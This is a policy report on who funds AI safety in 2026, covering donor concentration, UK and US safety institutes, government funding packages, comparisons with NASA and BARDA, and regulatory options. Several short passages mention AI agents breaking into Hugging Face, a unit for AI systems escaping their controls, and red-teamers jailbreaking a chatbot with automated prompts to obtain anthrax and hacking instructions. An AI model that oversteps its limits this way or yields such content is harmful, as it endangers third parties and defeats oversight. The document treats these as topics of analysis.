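Private donors can pay for small experiments that would hardly justify the paperwork of a government programme. The early grants that Habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* picks out as especially good include $316,000 for MATS, an eight-week programme pairing new researchers with mentors. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni now work in AI safety and security, though some of them would surely have done so anyway.

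Some small grants grow into institutions that companies and governments later need. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood Research was one of two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that such expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible for Redwood, which Coefficient helped get started and still funds.

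Donors also pay for policy work and for scrutiny of AI companies, which the companies have little reason to support. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, $783,000 for a centre that supports AI journalism and $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks how AI companies handle safety. But donors also limit what they fund. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommendation to one researcher because of public statements it found objectionable. The company that runs the fund's recommendation process also does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

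Donors cannot force AI companies to accept inspections, but Tallinn has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for companies that begin inspecting one another under independent supervision. The whole prize could reach $20 million. That might persuade a company that was already inclined to accept inspections, but it is tiny compared with a reluctant company's revenue.

Donors also cannot match the companies' spending on computing power. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget more for it, and a few million dollars can pay for useful experiments on existing models. But Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are about 800 times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Philanthropists could not build facilities on that scale or replace the chips every few years.

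### How concentrated the money is

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They take each funder's percentage share of the total, square it and add up the squares. One funder with all the money scores 10,000, and ten funders with equal shares score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of funders with equal shares that would produce the same score.

On the low estimates for 2026, the nine funders in the table give a total of $1,564 million. Coefficient gives 63.9 per cent of this, Longview 12.8 per cent and the OpenAI Foundation 8.3 per cent. Squaring each funder's percentage share and adding the results gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,370, as if the field had 2.3 equal funders. Coefficient accounts for 4,088 of the index, Longview for 164, the OpenAI Foundation for 69 and the other six together for 46.

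With the high estimates, the total is $1,974 million, Coefficient's share falls to 50.7 per cent, and the index falls to about 3,110, equivalent to 3.2 funders of equal size. The index falls because Coefficient's figure stays the same while most of the others rise. Both sets of estimates slightly understate the concentration, since Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Counting that as Coefficient's money would raise the index to about 3,260 with the high estimates and about 4,600 with the other estimates.

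If Coefficient left, an organisation with the same mix of funders as the whole field would lose between half and nearly two-thirds of its income, and some organisations would lose much more. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI thanked five funders for commitments made in 2025. But Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies grant records, lists $28,675,000 over three years from Coefficient alone, which is nearly all of the $30 million and about $9.6 million a year. Replacing it would take more than ten grants a year the size of the one that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for FAR.AI in 2025. That grant was $919,000, and most of it depended on other donors matching it.

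A single organisation that lost Coefficient's support might find another funder if it had enough reserves to keep its staff while it looked. But if Coefficient withdrew from the whole field, its grantees would all be asking the same few donors at once, much as the FTX Future Fund's grantees had to when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. To fill the gap, the other eight funders would have to double their giving on the high estimates, or nearly triple it on the low ones.

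### The call for more funders

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving itself argues that this is unhealthy. It points out that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, turns down some promising grants, including some to conservative policy groups. Those groups also benefit from having conservative donors, as groups working on European policy do from having European ones. A large funder can also miss opportunities. Coefficient admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work.

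Many Good Ventures grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. If a group limits Good Ventures to about half its budget, each extra dollar from someone else lets the group accept another dollar from Good Ventures. This works like a matching grant for the group, but the field as a whole gains less, because Good Ventures might otherwise have spent its dollar on a different safety project.

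Coefficient also considered the field too small. It estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety and security in 2024. It claimed that it could usually offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal spending on AI safety. Coefficient was recruiting those donors, and it published no calculation alongside the claim. The claim could still be true, because a donor without Good Ventures' restrictions can fund good projects that Good Ventures has passed over. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also had more projects than it could fund in 2025, and published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list for other donors.

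The six funders with 2025 figures gave about $559 million that year, and their index was about 5,550. The 2026 total is roughly three times as large, and the index is lower on either estimate. Astralis, which has more than a dozen donors and takes no money from major AI companies or their staff, hopes to reach $100 million for the year. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have materialised.

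Coefficient still accounts for between 42 and 59 per cent of the growth. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for a good deal of the rest, but it had no application route for AI safety work and had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. Without the foundation's money, the low-estimate index for 2026 would be about 5,110, not far below the 2025 figure. Organisations that want to criticise OpenAI, or to apply to a second large donor, therefore have fewer new options than the totals suggest.

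Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new donors, many of them from AI companies. It does not know how much money will come or when, but it is helping its grantees expand now because organisations take time to hire people and make plans. It says staff time is the main limit on expanding its own impact. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has about 75 people working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million it expects to commit this year.

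## Government AI safety institutes and public research grants

Governments pay for AI safety mainly by employing researchers to test advanced models and by giving grants to outside researchers. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded testing bodies, has a planned budget of about £60 million ($80 million) a year. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than twelve times as much to AI safety in 2026.

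### The UK AI Security Institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. That November he announced Britain's AI safety institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

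The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes. It has no founding law, so ministers could reorganise it or cut its budget without new legislation.

Published figures for the UK AI Security Institute's budget differ. DSIT's annual report (2026) lists £240 million for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year, while the institute gives a figure of £66 million per financial year. The £360 million in The Star's article must cover several years, so it is not comparable with the $10 million that the institute's American equivalent receives in one year. British departments agree budgets with the Treasury for several years at a time, so the institute can predict its income better than an American agency can, although Parliament must still approve the money each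 year.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. If 100 people all earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual budget, which also has to cover other staff, computing, grants and running costs. The pay limit is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to hiring than the size of the budget. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other researchers, so their value should not be counted in its budget.

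No law lets the institute demand access to a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements with the major developers. It has tested more than 30 models under these agreements. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models, although the institute says that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Companies decide what to share with the institute, and they may well disclose some of their methods and withhold others.

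### The British package of October 2026

By autumn 2026, security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models had increased the pressure on governments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 24 October, the British government announced roughly £600 million for AI, including an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the £120 million, although it does for a smaller item, £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. If the new money covers the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, the institute's planned budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it covers all four years of the current settlement, the budget would rise to £90 million a year. If the institute had to spend all the new money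 in one year, its budget would triple to £180 million and then fall back.

Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists the items in the government's announcement. They total £621 million, of which £415 million is for security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Four days later the Chancellor, John Healey, added £40 million in his Budget for a unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the whole package at more than £700 million, but the items with a published total come to £685 million.

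| Purpose | Items | Public money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | AI Security Institute, £120m; National Agentic Security Unit, £40m | £160m | 23% |
| Cyber defence | Centre for finding software vulnerabilities, £70m; National Cyber Shield, £60m; public services, £24m | £154m | 22% |
| Biosecurity | AI Biosecurity Lab, £100m; disease surveillance and countermeasures, £65m | £165m | 24% |
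| Industrial policy and economic research | Investment in British AI companies, £60m; research and procurement contracts, £60m; local projects, £30m; economic research, £23m; chip design academy, £18m; prize for public-service AI, £15m | £206m | 30% |

Less than a quarter of the Chancellor's package of more than £600 million is for AI safety, and a larger share goes to industrial policy and economic research. Some of the cyber defence money also supports industry, because the National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend important computer systems, includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cyber security companies (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*).

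The AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Some of the threats it prepares for could come from people using AI to make a pathogen. But early detection and vaccines would be just as useful against a natural pandemic, so most of this spending is biodefence.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as backed by up to £300 million, but only £100 million of that is public money. OpenAI will supply £100 million in computing power, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will supply up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. These contributions are as hard to value as OpenAI's billion-dollar offer of cybersecurity tools. The government hopes philanthropists will contribute too.

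The lab will be an independent nonprofit that depends on two companies for much of its AI. This dependence is less worrying than it would be at the AI Security Institute, because the lab's main job is to fight disease rather than to evaluate those companies' products.

### The American center

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

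The US center for AI safety receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. If Britain's extra money raises the institute's budget to £100 million, the US center's budget will be about a thirteenth as large. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

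CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also the center's acting director. The center has stopped publishing its research, which prompted questions from Congress in August. Officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

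In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" for the center's many duties. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later without endangering the bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

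The bill would authorise $120 million over six years, less than the extra £120 million that Britain announced in October. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the center's allocation was still $10 million a year in November. The authorisation would begin in fiscal 2027, but even if the bill becomes law, the appropriations committees could keep the allocation at $10 million a year when they finish the overdue spending bills for that year.

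### Other governments

The European Union has given its regulator much stronger legal powers. The AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on other parts of the act or on helping European companies use AI, so its headcount is not directly comparable with the British institute's.

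Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, or C$10 million a year. Singapore built its institute on a university research centre that had started with S$50 million in 2022. India's institute works through a network of universities and other partners. The Indian government allotted roughly 205 million rupees to "safe and trusted" AI when it approved its national AI programme in 2024, about 0.2 per cent of the programme's budget. These were initial sums and may have changed since.

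Japan opened its institute in 2024 inside an existing government technology agency, and South Korea opened one the same year inside a state-funded research institute. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides a legal basis for its institute. China's equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, links existing universities and laboratories. Because their safety researchers work for several employers, China's spending is particularly hard to compare with a single institute's budget.

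### Public research grants

The British institute gives grants as well as testing models. Its Challenge Fund has £5 million for research on AI misuse and the protection of critical systems, with up to £200,000 for each project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute also runs the larger Alignment Project.

The British government also wants to create a market for third-party evaluators. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) describes an £11 million fund for new ways of testing and verifying AI products. The fund may help businesses decide whether a product is reliable, but only some of the work it funds will concern severe harm from the most advanced models.

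Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure, set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme aims for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do in a particular setting, such as an electricity grid. Researchers first write a mathematical model of the grid and specify which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI system then proposes a plan for running the grid, along with a proof that the plan will avoid those outcomes. A simpler program checks the proof before anyone uses the plan. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate, and writing such a model for a whole economy would be far harder.

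A company would have little immediate reason to pay for this, since customers already buy AI systems without such proof. ARIA can wait longer for a result. It spent £152 million across all its programmes in 2025–26 and has £1.2 billion for the following four years. The law that created it also prevents ministers from dissolving it before 2032, a protection the AI Security Institute lacks.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the country's main public funder of basic research outside medicine, opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. It paid for university research on keeping AI systems safe in conditions not covered in their training. Coefficient Giving supplied $5 million of the total.

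University researchers now have less reason to rely on public research grants. In July 2026, members of Congress questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research to fund. Kratsios replied that NSF awards would still be based on merit (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

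Governments spend far more on promoting AI than on AI safety. At the same hearing, Kratsios described plans to spend $5 billion on AI for scientific research, 500 times CAISI's annual allocation. These plans helped define the budget of the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to strengthen American dominance in AI. The money will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities, and some of it could support safety research, though that is not the stated aim. It will come from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027.

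Britain also commits more public money to AI in general than to AI safety, though the imbalance is smaller. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, according to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is more than six times the £240 million originally planned for the AI Security Institute over the same period. The government has also promised up to £500 million to invest in and support British AI companies.

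### What a testing institute can do with the money

A small team can find serious faults in a model quite cheaply. The Star describes four experts at the British institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them detailed instructions. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the developers, who try to fix them.

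Showing that a fault is rare costs much more. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in every 10,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure, and needs about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. This is affordable if each attempt is a single question. But if each is a long task for an AI agent and costs $100 in computing power, testing for one kind of failure in one model costs $3 million, nearly a third of CAISI's annual funding.

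In July 2026 the British institute argued that cheap tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). One of the institute's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. A model that fails with a small computing budget might succeed with a larger one, which a criminal group or a foreign government could be willing to pay for.

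Larger budgets would help AI safety institutes, but would not give them the right to test models. American safety regulators can buy a car from a dealer, crash it into a wall and publish the results without the manufacturer's consent. An AI institute can usually buy access to a model once it is on sale. Unless a law requires developers to cooperate, the institute needs their consent to test a model before release or to examine a version without its safeguards.

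The British institute also cannot order a company to fix a fault or delay a release. It can publish its findings, which may embarrass a developer into acting. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and security experts cited them widely. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a way around a safeguard would help attackers, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company has fixed the problem.

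## State agencies with a mission against one catastrophe

Some public bodies that guard against other catastrophes have more authority than an AI institute. A mission agency is a public body with a legal duty to reduce a named risk, its own budget line, and the power to act. A well-equipped one also has a goal that outsiders can measure, technical staff, a rule for who warns whom in an emergency, and a duty to report to the legislature.

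NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which searches for dangerous asteroids, has most of these. So does the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines for use in a pandemic or after a biological, chemical or nuclear attack. Both are offices inside much larger organisations.

### The asteroid target

In 1994 Congress told NASA to plan how to find, within ten years, at least 90 per cent of near-Earth objects a kilometre or more across, according to a budget letter from Senator Kelly's office (2025). NASA announced in 2011 that it had passed 90 per cent. Congress had already set a harder target in 2005, for objects of at least 140 metres. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* measures progress against "statistically predicted populations", because nobody knows how many such objects exist. Astronomers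 count the asteroids in part of the sky and use that count to estimate the total, so NASA's percentage can change when they revise the estimate, even without new discoveries.

By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 per cent of the larger objects, up from 24 per cent in September 2014, according to an audit by its Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that pace, about two percentage points a year, it would reach 90 per cent in about 2048, 28 years late. Mainzer, the astronomer who leads the NEO Surveyor space telescope project, told Congress that existing telescopes are not sensitive enough to spot enough faint, distant asteroids. NEO Surveyor will detect asteroids' heat instead of reflected sunlight, which makes dark ones easier to find. Mainzer expects to reach the 90 per cent target 10 to 12 years after the telescope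 is in place, or about 2040 if it launches by June 2028 as planned.

Congress gave the NEO Surveyor telescope $300 million for fiscal 2026. If the rest of planetary defence received the $38 million that NASA requested, the total was about $338 million. In May, the American Geophysical Union reported that a committee bill for fiscal 2027 contains $283.7 million for the telescope (AGU, 2026). Because the telescope has its own budget line, Congress can see a cut to it and reverse it.

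The office that oversees all this has averaged the equivalent of 4.5 full-time employees since NASA created it in 2016, and in May 2025 only one civil servant worked there full time. It buys most of its expertise from outside by paying for telescopes in Arizona and Hawaii, a centre that collects observations from around the world, and another that calculates orbits.

The auditors considered this structure inadequate. They also found that planetary defence, despite being a clear legal duty, had lost out within NASA's science directorate, where many scientists value exploration above practical work. Two internal reviews in 2023 identified the problem, but officials told the auditors that neither had led to changes in funding, staffing or authority.

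Congress has been able to track the shortfall because the target is numerical. In 2022 it told NASA to prioritise the telescope and report every year on its progress and spending until the survey is 90 per cent complete.

### Deflection and warning

NASA has also shown that it can move an asteroid. In November 2021 it launched DART, a spacecraft designed to crash into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. Neither threatened the Earth. After the impact in September 2022, astronomers timed Dimorphos's passes in front of and behind its companion and found that its orbit had shortened from 11 hours 55 minutes to about 11 hours 23 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. The result may not carry over to an asteroid with a different structure, and NASA has not tested any other method of deflection.

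NASA's procedure for warning the government applies when an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Under NASA's *Notification and Communications Regarding Potential Near-Earth Object Threats* (2017), the planetary defence officer decides whether the evidence justifies a warning, and NASA's administrator informs the White House. The directive lists the recipients in order of priority:

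1. The National Security Council
2. The White House science office
3. The National Military Command Center
4. US Strategic Command
5. The State Department
6. The Department of Homeland Security, if the effects would reach American territory
7. US Northern Command

NASA informs Congress once the White House has acknowledged the warning. But it can warn other agencies without White House approval, as the National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) made clear. That could save time if an impact were hours away.

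NASA used the procedure in January 2025, when the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose above 1 per cent. The Space Review gives the asteroid's estimated size at the time as 40 to 90 metres. NASA notified the American agencies and the United Nations, and by the end of February further observations had reduced the estimated risk to almost nothing. The false alarm cost little, and no company had a reason to dispute it or ask for a delay.

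The arrangements for acting on a warning are less complete. In 2008 Congress told the White House science office to recommend which agency should lead a deflection campaign. NASA leads the planning, but it keeps no spacecraft ready to launch.

### How BioShield creates a market

Drug companies had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing an anthrax treatment, because they might never sell a dose without an anthrax attack. In 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress created Project BioShield, which lets the government promise to buy a product before it exists.

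The process works as follows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* and Kadlec (2013), in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act*:

1. The Department of Homeland Security determines that a particular agent, such as anthrax or smallpox, is a "material threat" to the country.
2. The Department of Health and Human Services decides that the country needs a drug or vaccine against it, and checks what is already available.
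3. The two departments propose a purchase to the White House budget office, which approves it on the president's behalf.
4. The health department signs a contract that fixes a quantity and a price, up to ten years before it expects delivery (eight under the original law).
5. The company can receive up to half the money early, as it meets agreed milestones, and gets the rest on delivery. If it fails, the government can cancel.

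Congress appropriated $5.593 billion in advance to cover purchases from 2004 to 2013, because a promise to pay in eight years is worth little if the money depends on eight more annual votes. Congress could still take the money back, and it eventually cancelled or redirected about 40 per cent of it.

Under the first contract, VaxGen, a small Californian company that had never licensed a vaccine, was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million. It missed its milestones, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. The contract protected taxpayers, who had paid only $1.5 million, but it produced no vaccine. The Government Accountability Office found that the government had signed too early, while basic technical problems remained. The government had also asked for 25 million doses within two years, which would have been unrealistic even for a larger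 manufacturer.

BioShield had removed the risk that nobody would buy the vaccine, but not the risk that it wouldn't work or that the company would run out of money before finishing it. Congress created BARDA in 2006 mainly to address these remaining risks. BARDA gives companies money and technical help while a product is too early in development for a BioShield contract, and it also manages the BioShield purchases.

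In 2006 the health department ordered 20,000 doses of raxibacumab, an antibody that blocks anthrax toxin, from the biotechnology company Human Genome Sciences. Deliveries to the national stockpile began in 2009, before the drug was licensed, as BioShield allows. The department then ordered 45,000 more doses. Researchers could not ethically infect people with anthrax, so they tested the drug's effectiveness in rabbits and monkeys and its safety in healthy volunteers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed it in December 2012. Including a later order from GlaxoSmithKline, which had bought Human Genome Sciences, the government committed $530 million for 125,000 doses, or about $4,200 each, which an ordinary buyer would be unlikely to pay for a drug it hoped never to use.

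BARDA has no equivalent of NASA's 90 per cent target, but outsiders can compare its purchases with the list of material threats. By January 2013 the list had 15 agents, and the government had bought products against four of them. In an emergency, the health secretary can authorise use of an unlicensed product if there is reason to believe it may be effective, its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate alternative is available.

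### What AI institutes have and lack

The table compares these two programmes with the British and American AI institutes.

| Component | NASA planetary defence | BARDA and BioShield | UK AI Security Institute | US AI center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes | Yes | No founding law | No founding law |
| Measurable goal | 90% of objects of at least 140 metres | A list of threats | None in law | None in law |
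| Own budget line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but small |
| Technical staff | Very few, plus outside experts | Yes | More than 100 | Yes |
| Power to buy or build | Telescopes and spacecraft | Drugs and vaccines | Tests, computing and research | Mainly tests |
| Emergency procedure | Written notification chain | Emergency use of unlicensed products | Government setting up a separate unit | None in law |
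| Reports to the legislature | Annual, required by law | Annual, required by law | Through its parent department | None required by a founding law |

The British institute employs far more technical experts than NASA's planetary defence office. It probably needs them, because it has to test AI models itself, whereas NASA's office can rely on a worldwide network of observatories to search for asteroids.

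The lack of a measurable goal is more serious. The institute can count the models it has tested, but it could test every model without making any of them safer. A better target might be how many hours skilled attackers need to get past a model's safeguards, or the share of leading models that outsiders test before release. Neither would measure the risk of catastrophe directly, but NASA's target doesn't either, since finding an asteroid does not deflect it. An imperfect target could still help Parliament or Congress decide whether an institute needs more money. The greater difficulty, which NASA does not face, is that a company can train a model to do well on a known test.

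Without a measurable standard, a government would also struggle to copy BioShield. BioShield relies on the FDA to judge whether a drug works, and no AI institute has an equally accepted test for safety tools. If a government promised to buy the first tool that reliably detects when an AI agent is deceiving its operators, a start-up could use that promise to attract investors. But the government might then have to pay for a tool that fails outside the laboratory, or argue with the developer over whether it met the contract.

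AI institutes also have no clear equivalent of NASA's notification chain. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the EU's AI Act requires reports to the AI Office. The American center has no founding law, so it has no guarantee of receiving such reports. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose the outside investigators, and it could have chosen less independent ones.

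The law requires NASA to send annual reports on asteroids. A similar duty for the American center would have helped when it stopped publishing its research and members of Congress had to ask why.

BARDA and AI institutes both depend on private companies. The companies BARDA works with make the remedy and want to sell it, while those an AI institute deals with make the hazard and may lose money if the institute finds a problem. Of the AI bodies, the European Union's AI Office is the closest to an agency with power to act, because it can test models without the companies' consent, but it has no numerical target for reducing the risk.

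### A larger standards center

The House bill to put the American center into law, so that a future administration could not simply abolish it, may be the easiest proposal to pass. The bill would also build on an existing staff experienced in testing models. OpenAI has called for more money for the center, which should help the bill but may also suggest that the company does not expect the center to cause it much trouble.

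Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, wants more than the $20 million a year it would authorise, but without an agreed goal it is hard to say how much the center needs. NASA's engineers had a target, to find 90 per cent of a population of asteroids, so they could estimate how sensitive a telescope they needed. Obernolte could instead propose a budget based on tasks, such as testing every leading American model before release.

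The center's future may also depend on a dispute over state AI laws. Roll Call reports that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan are drafting a broader bill that combines the center with safety rules for the most advanced models and would override many state AI laws. A member of Congress who supports the center might still vote against the bill because it would weaken state protections.

### A licensing regulator

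A licensing regulator could refuse a company permission to train or release a dangerous model. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed such an agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. It would license work on models above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework for an independent body to license advanced AI models.

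Licensing would solve the problem of access, because a company that refused a test would not get a licence. It would also require the company to show that its model was safe enough, instead of leaving a small public institute to prove that it was dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has this kind of power over American reactors.

The obvious objection is regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Most people who understand the newest models work for those companies or used to, and many who joined the regulator might hope to return at several times their public salary. Large developers could also afford a slow, expensive licence application that would ruin a small competitor. Higher public pay and a waiting period before staff could join a licensed company would reduce the risk of capture, and a high capability threshold for licences would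 exempt most small developers.

The regulator would also need a standard for deciding which systems pass. A nuclear inspector can use decades of records to estimate how often a pump fails, but nobody has such records for AI systems more capable than any before them. If the standard were vague, companies could challenge every refusal in court or appeal to the White House. Companies' early support for licensing does not guarantee that they will accept it later. In May 2025 Altman told another group of senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous.

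### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further and proposed a new cabinet-level department. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier models throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist being shut down. It would also enforce a ban on superintelligence and supervise the destruction of any that somebody built. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

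The case for a department is that a cabinet secretary could deal directly with the president and the heads of the largest companies. The AI center is a small unit within a larger agency, and NASA's planetary defence office shows how easily such a unit can lose out to its parent agency's other priorities. Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described its chances as unclear, and the bill has not become law.

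The ban would require the department to allow no superintelligence at all. The definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models already match experts in many fields, so the department would have to decide whether they were legal. Much of its early work could be defending that decision in court.

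Hiring would be a particular problem because the bill would pause advanced AI development until the regulator was running and had clear rules. Every month spent recruiting would extend the pause. Opponents of AI could gain by delaying the department, and companies would press it to open before it was ready. The AI center has already struggled to keep a director, and a new department would need hundreds of technical experts.

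A department would also be easier to politicise than a technical office. The president would choose its secretary, who could be lenient with a friendly company or harsh with a critical one. Sanders and Casar propose an independent advisory board of experts, which could make such favouritism more visible but could not overrule the secretary.

### Spreading the work across existing agencies

At the 2023 hearing where Altman called for a new agency, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued that existing regulators could already act in their own fields, and that AI's risks cut across many of those fields. A bank regulator knows what could cause a bank run, and a medical regulator knows how a faulty diagnosis could harm a patient. A new AI agency would have to learn both or depend on people who already have that knowledge.

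Britain organises its protection against biological threats this way. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) divides the work into 15 outcomes, each with one or more lead departments. For example, the environment department is responsible for cleaning up a contaminated site, and the Ministry of Defence for forensic work on microbes. Fourteen departments and agencies share a system that tracks outbreaks, and the government tested its plans in a national pandemic exercise. It reports progress on all 15 outcomes, though it is assessing its own work.

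Many bodies also share the work of American planetary defence. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy and Action Plan for Near-Earth Object Hazards* (2023) gives roles to 17 departments, agencies and offices. NASA finds the asteroids, for example, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency prepares for an impact. Sharing the work is easier when a lead agency produces the basic information for everyone else. A bank regulator could control how banks use an AI model, but it would struggle to discover that the model had learned to deceive its developers. Some public body would still need the right and the staff to examine the model itself, and it could then warn the bank regulator.

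## Fees and levies that make an industry pay for its own oversight

A government could pay experts to examine AI models by charging the industry instead of using general taxation. American nuclear plants cover most of the budget of the agency that inspects them, and drug companies pay the reviewers who decide whether their products can go on sale. Because these payments are compulsory, they need not give the industry control over its regulators.

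The table sets out three compulsory charges and one body that an industry runs for itself, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the rate | Who holds the money | Who spends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fees | Reactor owners and other licence holders | The NRC, following a formula in law | US Treasury | The NRC, after an annual appropriation |
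| Drug-review fees | Companies that apply to sell prescription drugs or already sell them | Congress, on terms the FDA negotiates with industry | The FDA's account at the Treasury | The FDA, after an annual appropriation |
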